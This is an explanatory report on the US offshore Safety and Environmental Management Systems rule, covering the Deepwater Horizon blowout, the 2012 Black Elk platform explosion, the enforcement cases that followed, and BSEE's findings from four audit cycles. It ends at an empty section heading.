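In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of production on the Outer Continental Shelf, the federally controlled seabed off the US coast, reported having a SEMS. By 2006 that share had fallen to about 60%, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), BOEMRE's notice announcing the final rule. BOEMRE replaced the Minerals Management Service in 2010 and was succeeded by BSEE in October 2011.

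BOEMRE also wrote that only 54% of operators had a SEMS in 2009, though it suspected that the real number was higher. The figure came from forms that operators sent in voluntarily between 1996 and 2006, in which an average of 70 out of 130 reported having one. All 13 of the most active operators had a SEMS, compared with 28 of the 76 least active, so most small companies had not adopted one voluntarily.

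In May 2006 the Minerals Management Service asked whether it should make SEMS compulsory, in whole or in part. It received eight comments. Four favoured making all of it compulsory, one wanted to keep it voluntary, and three preferred a voluntary system but favoured a partial mandate over a full one.

The agency chose a partial mandate. Its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2009), had four elements:

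- hazards analysis, at the level of both the whole facility and the single job
- management of change, which means reviewing the risks of a change before making it
- written operating procedures
- mechanical integrity, which means keeping equipment fit for use through inspection, testing and maintenance

Agency staff had chosen these four elements by reading accident records. In 33 investigations of major accidents between 2000 and 2007, they linked 19 accidents to hazards analysis, 18 to operating procedures, 15 to management of change and 12 to mechanical integrity. They also reviewed 1,443 incidents from 2001 to 2007 and found that only 25 resulted from a safety device failing. The agency's inspections concentrated on hardware, so they missed most of the problems.

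This was a good argument for looking beyond hardware, but weaker evidence that a SEMS would prevent accidents. The four categories are so broad that most accidents would fit at least one. The agency also reported that about 95% of 3,132 violation notices matched the four elements, but it had selected notices about unsafe work, badly maintained equipment and uncorrected hazards, which are close to the elements' definitions. Only 10 of the 1,443 incidents were losses of well control, so the data had little to do with blowouts.

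The Minerals Management Service wrote that it did not want SEMS to become a "paperwork exercise". Yet its cost estimate assumed that many small operators would buy a ready-made template for about $2,500 and not need to spend another $10,000 adapting it to their own operations.

Most companies and groups that commented wanted SEMS to stay voluntary. They said the industry's safety record was excellent. They also said the job safety analysis, a written review of one task before work begins, was the only part of the proposal likely to change how people behaved. Some suggested a mandate only for operators with poor records. BOEMRE later rejected that idea because an operator's past record was not the only guide to its risk.

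### The blowout

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling contractor Transocean. The explosion killed 11 workers, as Safety+Health's *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems* reported. Government scientists estimated that about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well 87 days later. In January 2011, a presidential commission blamed management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the company that cemented the well. BP had not adequately assessed the risks of late changes to the well's design and procedures. The crew misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed, and neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting the test.

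Those failings fall under management of change and operating procedures, two of the four elements in the 2009 proposal. However, BP was one of the largest producers in the Gulf, and by the regulator's count all of the most active operators already had a SEMS, so requiring one would not have been enough to prevent the blowout. Someone also had to check whether BP's system controlled decisions about the well.

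### The 2010 rule

BOEMRE published the final rule on 15 October 2010, while investigators were still trying to determine the cause of the blowout. The rule made all 13 elements of API RP 75 (third edition, 2004) mandatory. It took effect on 15 November 2010 and gave operators until 15 November 2011 to have a SEMS in place.

The agency justified the larger mandate with the same accident data it had used to justify requiring four elements. It added that a SEMS would work best as a whole, that some commenters had asked for the full standard, and that federal law requires agencies to use private standards where they can. In February 2024, BSEE wrote that BOEMRE had wanted to focus more on preventing major incidents. That explanation fits the timing better, since the main change since 2009 was the blowout.

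One commenter warned that an operator starting from nothing could not analyse every facility, write all its procedures and set up audits within a year. BOEMRE replied that a year was enough. Angelo Pinheiro, a safety specialist who represented the American Petroleum Institute on a standards committee, supported safety management systems but said in *Coming to Grips with SEMS* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) that the government had "hastily legislated" this one. He would have preferred to phase it in. The rule should not have surprised the industry, because the regulator had been promoting such systems since 1993 and had asked about a full mandate in 2006. But small operators that had never had a SEMS had the most work to do, with the fewest staff.

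### The 2013 revision and the 17 elements

BSEE revised the rule on 5 April 2013, adding four elements to the original 13. According to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet*, operators had until 4 June 2014 to comply with everything except the new auditing requirements, which applied from 4 June 2015. The table summarises the 17 elements as of August 2026, based on the government's online edition of the rule, the eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. The last four are the 2013 additions.

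| Element | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| General | Set goals, provide resources, name responsible managers and review the system at least yearly |
| Safety and environmental information | Keep design data, such as pressure limits and descriptions of alarms and well controls |
| Hazards analysis | Analyse the hazards of each facility and of individual jobs |
| Management of change | Review changes to equipment, procedures, staff, materials or operating conditions before making them |
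| Operating procedures | Write instructions for start-up, normal work, shutdown and emergencies |
| Safe work practices | Set safe methods of work and criteria for choosing contractors |
| Training | Train its own staff and verify that contractors' workers have training |
| Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and maintain critical equipment |
| Pre-startup review | Check new or significantly modified facilities before they start up |
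| Emergency response and control | Write emergency plans and test them in drills |
| Investigation of incidents | Investigate serious incidents and those that could have been serious |
| Auditing | Have outside auditors lead a regular examination of the whole system |
| Recordkeeping | Keep audits for six years and job safety analyses for two |
| Stop-work authority | Let anyone stop work that creates an imminent danger |
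| Ultimate work authority | Make clear who has the final say on a facility at all times |
| Employee participation | Consult employees and write a plan for involving them |
| Reporting unsafe conditions | Tell workers how to report dangers and violations to BSEE |

Stop-work authority lets any worker, whether employed by the operator or a contractor, halt a job or refuse a task "without fear of reprisal" if the work could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Work may restart only when the person with ultimate work authority decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing. When a drilling rig is attached to a platform, the operator must name one person with authority over both.

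The revision also tightened the requirements for job safety analyses. The crew's immediate supervisor must lead and sign the analysis, everyone doing the job must sign it, and the person in charge of the facility must approve it before work starts. One analysis can cover a repeated job as long as the people, equipment, procedures and surroundings stay the same. An auditor can easily check for signatures, but signatures do not prove that the crew discussed the hazards.

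Under the 2010 rule, an operator could use its own qualified staff for the audit. Since June 2015 it has had to hire an accredited audit firm, which the rule calls an audit service provider. A separate organisation, approved by BSEE, accredits these firms. The leader of the audit team must come from the firm and have no ties to the operator, but the other members may be the operator's employees, who know the system best but may be reluctant to criticise it. Chris Kuiper, a safety consultant, said in 2012 that few people were qualified to lead such audits, and that some of the larger consulting firms could not ethically audit systems they had helped to write.

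### The audit cycle

An operator must have its first audit within two years of putting its SEMS in place, and another every three years. The three years run from the start of one audit to the start of the next. Each audit follows the same steps:

1. At least 30 days beforehand, the operator sends BSEE an audit plan. BSEE may change the list of facilities that the auditors will visit.
2. The auditors examine every element of the system and identify deficiencies.
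3. Within 60 days of the end of the audit, the operator sends BSEE the report and a corrective action plan, which must give a schedule and name the person responsible for correcting each deficiency.
4. BSEE reviews the plan and tells the operator if the schedule is unacceptable or the proposed actions would not solve the problem.
5. BSEE may check later that the operator carried out the corrections and that they worked.

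BSEE can also order an extra audit at the operator's expense, or carry one out itself, if an accident or inspection raises concerns. If the system does not meet the rule, BSEE can issue a violation notice, impose a civil penalty or begin proceedings that could end the operator's right to operate offshore.

In 2010 BOEMRE explained how it would use these powers. If a regular audit found violations and the operator reported them all with a schedule for correcting them, the agency would consider this before issuing a notice. A notice would be more likely if the operator then missed its own deadlines. This policy resembles the FAA's Compliance Program and has a similar justification, since an operator that expected a penalty for every deficiency would have a reason to hire auditors who found few. But it also makes the corrective action plan the main means of enforcement, and BSEE reported in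 2024 that many of the corrections operators proposed were superficial and did not address the underlying cause.

The requirements are stricter for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. Operators there must have every facility audited each year they drill, and BSEE may shut down operations if it is not satisfied with the corrective action plan or with progress on it.

### What the rule leaves to the operator

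An operator must show its SEMS to BSEE on request but, unlike operators under the British and Norwegian systems, does not need approval before it starts work. In 2006, commenters opposed requiring the regulator to approve each plan, partly because it might lack the staff or expertise.

The hazards analysis must cover previous incidents, the available controls and the possible effects if those controls fail. People with experience of the operation must carry out the analysis. But the rule sets no scale for rating risks and no maximum acceptable risk, so an offshore operator has much the same freedom to set its own as an airline has under Part 5.

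The rule is also weak on follow-through, because the operator "must" do the analysis but only "should" make sure that someone resolves the recommendations. For a new or significantly modified facility, a later section requires a check that the operator has implemented them "as appropriate". Coglianese and Lazer described this gap between making a plan and carrying it out.

The stated goal of a SEMS is to promote safety by "ensuring all personnel aboard a facility are complying with the policies and procedures" in it. Workers can comply fully with a poor procedure, but BSEE also has the power to evaluate whether a SEMS is effective at preventing incidents.

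### How the rule reaches contractors

All 11 people killed in the blowout worked for contractors, not for BP, but the rule requires only operators to have a SEMS. Nearly every comment on the 2009 proposal mentioned contractors, and some came from firms that feared they would need their own SEMS. Drilling contractors wanted to move between operators without rewriting their systems each time.

BOEMRE made the operator responsible for the duties concerning contractor safety. Before hiring a contractor, the operator must evaluate the contractor's safety record and make sure it has written safe work practices. The two must agree in writing on safety policies before work begins. The operator must also verify the workers' skills and periodically evaluate their performance. Contractors that provide catering, cleaning and other domestic services are exempt. The rule covers a mobile drilling rig only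 while it is attached to the seabed, and does not change the Coast Guard's authority.

The rule can therefore affect contractors who are not directly subject to it. Kuiper said contractors often asked him why operators were auditing them if SEMS did not apply to them. He told them that those who took SEMS seriously were more likely to keep getting work. That pressure depends on the operator, because BSEE's penalties for a deficient SEMS apply to the company required to have one. After the 2012 Black Elk explosion, courts had to consider whether the government could prosecute contractors under its wider offshore rules.

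### The fourth edition and the 2026 merger

The American Petroleum Institute published a fourth edition of API RP 75 in December 2019. The new edition reorganised the standard into 14 elements and built four principles into each: commitment, risk management, human performance and continual improvement. In its 2024 review, BSEE supported adopting this edition and wrote that the existing requirements concentrated on documentation and did too little to combine the elements into a single approach to risk.

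BSEE has not yet adopted the fourth edition of API RP 75. A federal rule that makes an industry standard binding applies only to the edition it names, so the agency has to issue another rule to adopt a later one. BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed a planned proposal, called SEMS III, that would adopt the fourth edition, cover the cybersecurity of the systems that control offshore equipment and update the audit requirements. In June 2026 BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) added 23 industry standards to the offshore regulations and updated 40 others, but its summary of the safety standards does not include API RP 75. In August 2026 the SEMS rule still referred to the standard by its third-edition title. BSEE has said it will consider proposals from individual operators to adjust their systems along the lines of the fourth edition.

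SEMS III might not be permanent even if BSEE issues it. The same agenda includes a proposal for all future offshore regulations to expire five years after they take effect unless the government extends them.

The regulator has also changed. The government broke up the Minerals Management Service after the blowout, partly because the agency both leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental campaign group NRDC, says an independent commission found that this created dangerous conflicts of interest. In April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge BSEE with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Interior Secretary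 signed the order creating the combined Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July.

The department expects the merger to improve coordination and reduce duplication, and says it will keep all existing safety protections. Democrats and environmental groups say the merger reverses a central reform of 2010. The same agency now leases the seabed to operators and reviews their audits and corrective action plans, though the merger does not itself change what a SEMS must contain.

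## What did the 2012 Black Elk explosion show about the offshore rule?

On 16 November 2012, a year and a day after the deadline for offshore operators to have a SEMS in place, an explosion on a platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed three workers. The operator, Black Elk Energy, had a SEMS manual, a BSEE-approved welding plan and a policy that let workers stop unsafe jobs, but the crew still welded a pipe containing flammable vapour.

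### The job and the contractors

The platform, West Delta 32 E, stood about nine miles off Louisiana, and bridges joined it to two others. Production had stopped in August because a hurricane had damaged a neighbouring company's platform, which received the oil. Black Elk used the shutdown to upgrade its equipment. The neighbouring company expected to finish its repairs by 15 November. On 7 November Black Elk's construction superintendent wrote that he had eight to ten days of work left and "cannot afford to be delayed", according to BSEE's investigation report (2013).

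No Black Elk employee was present on the day of the explosion. Compass Engineering supplied a consultant to manage the construction. Grand Isle Shipyard supplied the construction crew, including workers from the Philippines hired through a subcontractor, DNR. Wood Group ran the production equipment and supplied the person in charge of the platforms. He was responsible for making areas safe for hot work, which means welding, grinding and other work that produces sparks.

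One of the jobs was to install a valve on the unit that measures oil before it enters the pipeline, and connect it to a pipe leading to an oil tank. Black Elk had cancelled this job in February, partly to look for a way of doing it without welding on the platform. In November the person in charge believed that the crew would only bolt on ready-made pipework, but the pipework had gone missing. According to the court ruling in *USA v. Black Elk Energy Offshore, et al* (Jones, 2017), a Black Elk manager decided to have it rebuilt, which required welding. Welding may have been part of the plan all along, though. BSEE's report reproduces an illustration from Black Elk's change paperwork with a caption that mentions welded flanges.

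The people involved also disagreed about who had ordered the welding. The crew's supervisor said the Compass consultant had given him instructions for the hot work the evening before. The consultant said he had told the supervisor to leave the pipework until another job was finished, and that he knew nothing about any welding there.

### The explosion

That morning the crew cut out two feet of the pipe with an air-powered saw, which makes no sparks. The pipe carried liquid to the tank from the platforms' sumps, which were still running. So much water flowed from the first cut that workers put a bucket under it. The supervisor thought the water was condensation from the saw. A worker then smoothed the edges with an electric grinder, which threw off sparks.

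As three men prepared to weld on a flange, one asked the others if they smelled gas, but nobody answered. At about 9 am the first weld ignited the vapour. According to modelling by consultants working for Black Elk, the flame travelled through the pipe into the tank and then through a shared vent line into two more tanks in less than two seconds. The three tanks tore loose from their bases. Two landed in the sea, and the third hit a crane and fell back onto the platform, where the spilled oil caught fire.

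Ellroy Corporal and Jerome Malagapo died in the accident, and Avelino Tajonera died in hospital a week later. BSEE director Salerno said three other workers were seriously injured (*BSEE Director's Statement on Black Elk Report*, 2013).

### What the paperwork covered

Most of the documents that a SEMS calls for existed, but they did not describe this job or nobody followed them.

| Safeguard | What existed | What happened |
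|---|---|---|
| Hot-work permit | An approved welding plan and a signed permit | The permit did not list the area where the crew was welding |
| Job safety analysis | Forms signed by the crew | The forms were vague and did not describe the job |
| Isolation of pipes and tanks | A ban on welding until the contents were inert | Nobody isolated the pipe or made its contents inert |
| Management of change | Change paperwork and BSEE's approval of the modification | The person in charge did not know the job involved welding |
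| Contractor management | A safe work manual | Black Elk had no documented safety agreement with its main contractors |
| Stop-work authority | A company policy | Nobody stopped the job |

Black Elk's welding plan required the person in charge to inspect the area and authorise the work in writing, but he left the permits to an entry-level operator who had never issued one before 10 November. The operator said his only training was being told to copy the previous day's permit and ask if he had questions. The operator issued one permit a day for the whole platform. One worker was supposed to watch for fire in three areas on different decks.

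The crew signed job safety analyses every morning. Their supervisor told investigators that he "kinda" read them, because "they always say the same thing".

The person in charge said he would have made the pipe safe if he had known about the welding, and that he had sent the entry-level operator to the crew's morning meeting to report back. The operator said he was there only for breakfast and was not listening. The supervisor relied on the consultant's assurance, given when the crew arrived about a week earlier, that the pipes were clear. The surviving workers from the job knew what precautions they should have taken, but they trusted their supervisor and took none, so retraining them in the procedures would probably not have been enough.

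The clearest defect in the SEMS itself was its handling of contractors. BSEE found no record of the required safety agreements with Compass, Grand Isle or Wood Group. Black Elk also had no way to ensure that they followed its safe work practices. ABSG Consulting, which Black Elk had hired to investigate, concluded that the contractors had failed to follow standard safety practices, according to Offshore Engineer's *Contractors blamed in Black Elk incident report*. That was true, but Black Elk had a duty to check that the contractors followed those practices.

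The rule did not yet require stop-work authority in 2012. Black Elk already had such a policy, but several workers feared being sent home if they kept complaining. They had told their supervisor that one gas detector lost its charge within half a day and the other alarmed constantly. They said he told them to hang one up as a "decoration". He insisted the only fault was one weak battery, but investigators did not believe him. Data from the detectors showed that nobody had switched them on since 14 November.

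### Warnings before the explosion

Black Elk became an offshore operator in March 2010 and grew quickly, as Colgan had. It had 40 platforms and rigs at the end of 2010 and 98 by late 2012. BSEE issued it 60 notices of violation in 2010 and 156 in the first ten months of 2012. BSEE also inspected it more often, so the rate was about 1.4 violations per inspection in both years. The rising total therefore reflects the company's growth more than any decline in its performance. But its performance was poor from the start, and in 2013 BSEE was still telling it to bring its compliance closer to the Gulf average.

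BSEE had fined Black Elk $307,000 for leaving a leaking underground safety valve unrepaired for 117 days. In October 2011, six workers went to hospital after a job involving an acid-based chemical. In April 2012, a BSEE district manager warned the company that it had to improve. That June, Black Elk's operations supervisor wrote in an email that he was "bending the rules" by letting the West Delta platforms keep producing. In October 2012, BSEE found 45 violations at nine other Black Elk facilities.

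These inspections showed that Black Elk was a weak operator, but they were not audits of its SEMS. The first regular audit was not yet due, and BSEE's published history of its actions on Black Elk lists no audit before the explosion. An audit could have found that the contractor agreements were missing, because auditors ask for such documents. It would very likely have missed the copied permits, because the person who copied them had started only six days before the explosion.

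### What BSEE ordered afterwards

Five days after the explosion, BSEE (2012) ordered Black Elk to stop all hot work until it had appointed a safety manager and shown that it had improved hazard identification, training and oversight. The company also had to hire independent auditors, joined by BSEE auditors, to examine its SEMS and look for patterns in its violations since 2010. If it did not improve, it could lose the right to operate any of its facilities.

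Black Elk Energy's *Performance Improvement Plan (PIP)* (2012) promised a safety coordinator on every major job and awards for workers who stopped unsafe work. The audit began in January 2013. BSEE's *Performance Improvement Plan* (2013), a letter sent that September, reported progress, but 13 deficiencies from the audit were still open and inspectors had found new serious violations since January. In May 2014, BSEE's regional director, Herbst, told the company in *Performance Improvement Plan* (2014) that it had met the plan's requirements.

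BSEE could therefore make a weak operator rebuild much of its safety management within about 18 months. The agency could have ordered the audit earlier, based on the poor inspection results.

### What one accident can prove

The explosion shows that an operator can have a legally required safety management system without controlling dangerous work. It cannot show how often this happens or whether the rule reduced accidents on average, because any accidents the rule prevented left no investigation report and Black Elk's record was worse than the industry's.

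In November 2014 a contract worker died in an explosion while his crew was cleaning a vessel on a Fieldwood Energy platform, and BSEE again found failures in basic safety management. Estimating the rule's effect would take more than these two cases. Researchers would need to compare the number of accidents relative to the amount of work done, either before and after the rule or between similar companies.

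The explosion also came too early to be good evidence of how well the audit cycle works. It is stronger evidence that a company can have the required documents without controlling its hazards.

### Violations, charges and a bankrupt operator

BSEE's investigators listed many failings in Black Elk's SEMS, but none of the 40 violations they recommended cited the SEMS rule. The investigators instead cited more specific rules about welding, gas detectors and pollution, along with a general duty to work safely. A missing gas detector is easier to prove than an inadequate management system. In November 2013 BSEE issued 41 notices of violation to Black Elk, Wood Group, Grand Isle and Compass. According to BSEE's *Notices Sent to Black Elk and Contractors*, the agency would also review them for civil penalties. The contractors challenged their notices, but the case paused when the government opened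 a criminal investigation, according to Katten's *Fifth Circuit To Decide Whether BSEE Can Regulate Contractors*.

In November 2015 the Justice Department announced charges against Black Elk, Grand Isle, Wood Group and three individuals. The charges under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main law on offshore drilling, were also based on the welding rules. Prosecutors charged Black Elk and Grand Isle with involuntary manslaughter as well.

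Black Elk pleaded guilty in May 2017 and accepted a $4.2 million penalty, and prosecutors agreed to drop its manslaughter charges, according to Insurance Journal's *Black Elk Energy Agrees to $4.2M Penalty Over Deadly Gulf Oil Platform* (2017). The company was convicted of eight felonies under the offshore law and one misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act. By then it was bankrupt. The government had to claim the fine alongside other creditors, and how much it would collect was unclear, according to Fox Business' *$4.2 million penalty approved in deadly 2012 platform fire*.

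The other five defendants pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Water Act. Interior Department OIG's *Negligent Workers Who Triggered Fatal Explosion in Gulf of Mexico Sentenced* puts the total for all six at $6,505,000 in fines and 168 months of probation. According to the Justice Department, Wood Group admitted in a separate case that employees who had fallen behind on inspections and maintenance at other facilities had falsified reports to BSEE.

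### Can BSEE hold contractors responsible?

In *United States v. Moss*, decided in September 2017, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a lower court's dismissal of the charges against the contractors under the offshore law. The welding rules are addressed to "you", which the regulations define as the leaseholder, the operator and a few similar parties, but not contractors.

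Prosecutors relied on another provision, which makes the leaseholder, the operator and "the person actually performing the activity" jointly responsible for complying. Judge Jones wrote for the court that joint responsibility is a concept from civil law, and that the provision was meant to stop operators from escaping their duties by hiring contractors. She also noted that the government had almost never enforced these rules against contractors in more than 60 years. When BOEMRE issued the SEMS rule in 2010, it wrote that it "does not regulate contractors; we regulate operators". BSEE changed that position in 2011, but did not set out its new policy of citing contractors until three months before the explosion.

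The court's concern about fair warning is reasonable, especially in a criminal case. But the ruling leaves a gap in enforcement where contractors do the dangerous work. Prosecutors can still use the Clean Water Act, as they did here, but that law punishes the oil spill, not the unsafe welding. It may not apply if an accident kills workers without causing pollution.

BSEE had also lost a civil case in December 2016, when a federal court in Louisiana ruled that the agency could not penalise Island Operating, a contractor, over a chemical spill and fire on an Apache platform. Blank Rome's *The Courts Strike Down Oilfield Contractor Penalty Liabilities* explains that this court based its decision on the offshore law itself, which it read as placing safety duties only on holders of leases and permits. BSEE dropped its appeal in December 2017.

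The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the law allows BSEE to regulate contractors. The law firm Baker Donelson noted that BSEE could try to rewrite its regulations to name contractors, which could force the courts to settle the question. If the courts agreed with the judge in the Island case, Congress would have to change the law before BSEE could regulate them.

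## What have audits of offshore operators found?

When Black Elk's platform exploded in November 2012, operators still had a year to complete their first regular SEMS audits. By late 2023 they had sent BSEE about 250 audit reports over four cycles. Almost every operator now has all 17 elements of a SEMS, but auditors keep finding failures in the few elements that most directly control dangerous work. The reports are weaker evidence on whether the systems reduce the risk of a blowout, partly because auditors seldom visit drilling rigs and because operators choose and pay the auditors.

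### What the National Academies advised

In *Conclusions and Recommended Approach*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2012 Special Report 309, a committee of experts advised BSEE to give more weight to workers' attitudes and actions than to paperwork when judging a SEMS. A company that faces penalties for missing forms will concentrate on producing forms. The committee suggested that auditors ask an operator to show how it knows its process for managing change is working, rather than ask whether it has one. A company with a sound system should be able to answer, and even to describe the weak points.

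The committee thought no single method would be enough, so it recommended combining inspections, audits, performance indicators and anonymous reports from whistleblowers. Auditors would interview crews, watch them work and ask for demonstrations, and BSEE would recheck some of the audits itself. Each operator would propose an audit schedule based on its risks and submit it to BSEE for approval. This schedule would replace the fixed three-year interval and the minimum sample of 15% of facilities.

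BSEE inspectors generally could not fly in an operator's helicopter, eat its food or sleep on its platform. These restrictions guarded against conflicts of interest but left inspectors little time to talk to the crew. Every other offshore regulator the committee consulted used operators' transport and accommodation, and the committee asked BSEE to reconsider the restrictions.

### What 96% compliance meant

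The first audits were due by 15 November 2013. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BSEE cites 12 offshore operators for not meeting SEMS deadline*, 73 operators (86%) met the deadline and BSEE cited the 12 that missed it. By July 2014 the compliance rate had reached 96%, and three operators were still under enforcement orders.

The rate counts operators whose audits showed that a SEMS existed and was in use, however many deficiencies the auditors found. Morris (2014), in *SEMS Program Summary*, a memo to BSEE's director, wrote that the figure "tells only a small part of the story". Auditors mostly looked for evidence such as written procedures and seldom assessed whether the procedures reduced risk. For example, many operators reported that they met all the requirements for managing change, but gave little evidence that they had defined which changes would trigger a review.

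Some operators submitted only a completed checklist. Oil & Gas Journal's *OTC* describes reports ranging from a blank spreadsheet to a narrative as thorough as a financial audit. BSEE also heard that some operators had done several audits to avoid reporting serious failures. They apparently feared that BSEE would treat any failure as proof of a deficient SEMS.

Morris judged the reports too varied for statistical analysis. Companies that already had a safety management system had mostly matched it to the new rule, while those without one had concentrated on meeting the requirements. Few operators in either group gave evidence that they used SEMS to manage risk. BSEE has given the number of reports as both 83 and 87.

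### Accredited auditors and better reports

The Center for Offshore Safety, an industry group associated with the American Petroleum Institute, accredits the outside audit firms that operators have had to use since June 2015. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations* (2020), which includes the agency's reviews of the first two audit cycles, says that accreditation made the audit reports more consistent.

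BSEE analysed 60 audit reports from the second cycle, which ended in 2017. In 65% of the reports, the auditors concluded that the operator had a SEMS and routinely used it. In another 22%, they found that the operator was still setting one up, and in the rest they gave no overall opinion. The operators with a working SEMS produced more than 85% of offshore energy.

A low number of deficiencies can also mean that auditors missed problems. Only 7% of deficiencies in the second cycle concerned the four elements added in 2013, which include stop-work authority. BSEE's inspectors and accident investigators doubted that workers used this authority as routinely as the auditors had recorded. Black Elk also had a stop-work policy, and an auditor who checked only the document would have found no deficiency.

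The third audit cycle ran from mid-2017 to mid-2020 and produced 52 reports. Problems with the design of a SEMS fell from 41% to 26% of deficiencies, while failures to follow existing procedures rose from 39% to 50%. Companies had written most of the procedures they needed, but their workers did not follow them consistently.

Auditors found an average of 11 deficiencies per report at companies operating mainly in shallow water and 5 at those operating mainly in water deeper than 200 metres. The shallow-water companies generally had older platforms closer to shore. BSEE suggested that deepwater operators had more experience with safety management. But auditors must visit at least 15% of each operator's facilities, so they also have more places to find faults at a company with dozens of old platforms.

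### How far progress stalled

BSEE's analysis of the fourth audit cycle, published in February 2024, covers 50 reports on audits conducted between late 2020 and late 2023. The agency compared deficiencies in five elements that had caused trouble in earlier cycles with deficiencies in the other twelve.

| Cycle | Reports | Deficiencies per report | In the five elements | In the other twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
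| First, 2012 to mid-2014 | 87 | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Second, 2014 to mid-2017 | 60 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Third, mid-2017 to mid-2020 | 52 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Fourth, late 2020 to late 2023 | 50 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Five elements accounted for 63% of deficiencies in the fourth cycle: safe work practices, mechanical integrity, hazards analysis, operating procedures and management of change. The regulator's partial proposal of 2009 included all but safe work practices, so its staff had already identified four of the areas where operators would struggle most, though not how to fix the problems.

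Many of the deficiencies resembled the failures at Black Elk. Crews did not consistently follow rules on hot-work permits or on locking off equipment before repairs. Companies had not reviewed their safety agreements with contractors. Some job safety analyses left out obvious hazards such as falling objects, and not everyone doing the job had taken part in discussing the hazards. Auditors also found critical equipment that nobody had inspected, and printed procedures that differed from the electronic versions.

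BSEE called this "stalled progress" and also pointed to injury and spill rates that had stopped improving. The audit figures support that description if the comparison starts with the second cycle, when auditors found 4.7 deficiencies per report in these elements. But since the third cycle, the number has fallen from 5.7 to 4.9, and the share of audits with at least one deficiency has fallen in each of the five elements, for example from 56% to 48% in hazards analysis. Auditors also recorded good practices less often in all five, so they may have been writing down fewer findings of every kind.

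Mechanical integrity accounted for 11% of deficiencies in the second cycle and 19% in the fourth. Ageing equipment may explain part of the increase. The share of deepwater platforms that were at least 20 years old rose from 17% in 2012 to 47% by the end of the fourth cycle. A new platform can stay in good condition for years despite poor maintenance, so some of the neglect that auditors reported may have begun long before they could see its effects.

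The other twelve elements improved more clearly. They include training, emergency response, accident investigation and the safety information that operators keep about their equipment. Deficiencies in them fell by about 40% between the second and fourth cycles, and BSEE found the remaining deficiencies less worrying on average. Operators had set up programmes for all 17 elements and largely followed their own practices. There was also progress within the five troublesome elements, as fewer companies had omitted the hazard analysis of a whole facility or done it badly.

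Some of the improvement may come from companies leaving the industry. Bankruptcies and mergers reduced the number of operators, and if the weakest were more likely to disappear, the average would improve even if no other operator did. The division into five and twelve elements is also slightly misleading, because the "general" element, which covers leadership, goals and resources, had more deficiencies in the fourth cycle than management of change did. BSEE kept management of change among the five to make comparison with earlier cycles easier.

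The agency's comparison of deepwater and shallow-water operators is less reliable. The agency gives an average of 9.5 deficiencies per report for deepwater operators and 11.5 for the others, but 7.8 for all operators together, and an overall average cannot be lower than both group averages. The apparent rise at deepwater companies, from 5 deficiencies to 9.5, is therefore poor evidence that their systems got worse.

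A count of deficiencies gives an out-of-date calibration certificate the same weight as a missed inspection of critical equipment. A stricter auditor will also report more deficiencies at the same company.

### Quick fixes and repeated findings

BSEE sorted the corrections in operators' fourth-cycle corrective action plans by whether they addressed an underlying cause or only what the auditor had seen. When auditors found lifting slings with unreadable identification tags, one operator only removed the slings. Another operator emailed its accident investigators to remind them to include corrective actions in their reports.

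In the five troublesome elements, such superficial fixes made up 17% to 34% of proposed corrections, with the highest share in mechanical integrity. Most of the others would create a process or improve how people used an existing one. Only 5% to 10% would check whether a process was working and improve it if it was not. For example, one operator updated its software to review each year whether workers were following the procedure for locking off equipment, which can reveal a problem that returns after an audit.

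BSEE made these classifications itself, based on what operators proposed, not on the results. It concluded that most plans contained steps that could make a difference, but that operators rarely explained how they would keep a correction working across all their facilities. A few plans still did not fully address the deficiency after BSEE had asked for improvements.

Three of the 50 audit reports noted that an operator had failed to correct deficiencies from an earlier audit, despite having had enough time. Two of these cases concerned mechanical integrity. At one company, auditors found no systematic way of tracking problems found in inspections until they were fixed. The third case concerned missing revision dates on documents, which is much less serious. The count is small, but it includes only repeat deficiencies that auditors noticed and mentioned.

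BSEE proposed requiring operators to explain how each correction would prevent the problem from recurring. It also wanted to tell senior managers that they could face enforcement if they ignored warnings about inadequate corrections.

BSEE blamed part of the problem on its own rule. The rule requires operators to analyse each facility's hazards at long intervals and to write job safety analyses for individual tasks, but BSEE thought managing risk often required a broader approach that connected the two. Auditors used checklists based on the same requirements. The National Academies had warned of a similar problem twelve years earlier.

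### The rigs that auditors missed

Drilling rigs are among the facilities SEMS auditors are least likely to visit, even though an explosion on a rig led regulators to make the SEMS rule much broader. Of the 48 rigs and related vessels working offshore in early 2023, auditors had visited 13 during the fourth audit cycle and 24, or half, at any time since 2012. By comparison, they had visited about 84% of production facilities in water deeper than 200 metres at least once.

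According to BSEE, many rigs work under short contracts and then leave US waters, so they may not be there during an audit. BSEE also says that operators prefer to leave rigs out of their audit plans. Operators argue that a newly hired rig has too few records to examine, and that they would learn little from auditing one that is about to leave.

These arguments are reasonable for a single rig, but together they can exempt a rig both when it arrives and when it leaves. A new crew working under unfamiliar procedures is also a good reason for an audit. BSEE can change the list of facilities in an audit plan, but it doubted that the current rule would let it require the inclusion of active rigs.

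Auditors also rarely examined well abandonment or the smaller units that repair and maintain wells. This gap in coverage grew as companies dismantled more old platforms. Offshore construction, a category that includes much of this work, took 13.9 million hours of labor in 2022, more than in any of the previous six years. The audits are therefore better evidence about production platforms than about drilling, where the risk of a blowout is a particular concern.

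### The Chemical Safety Board's criticism

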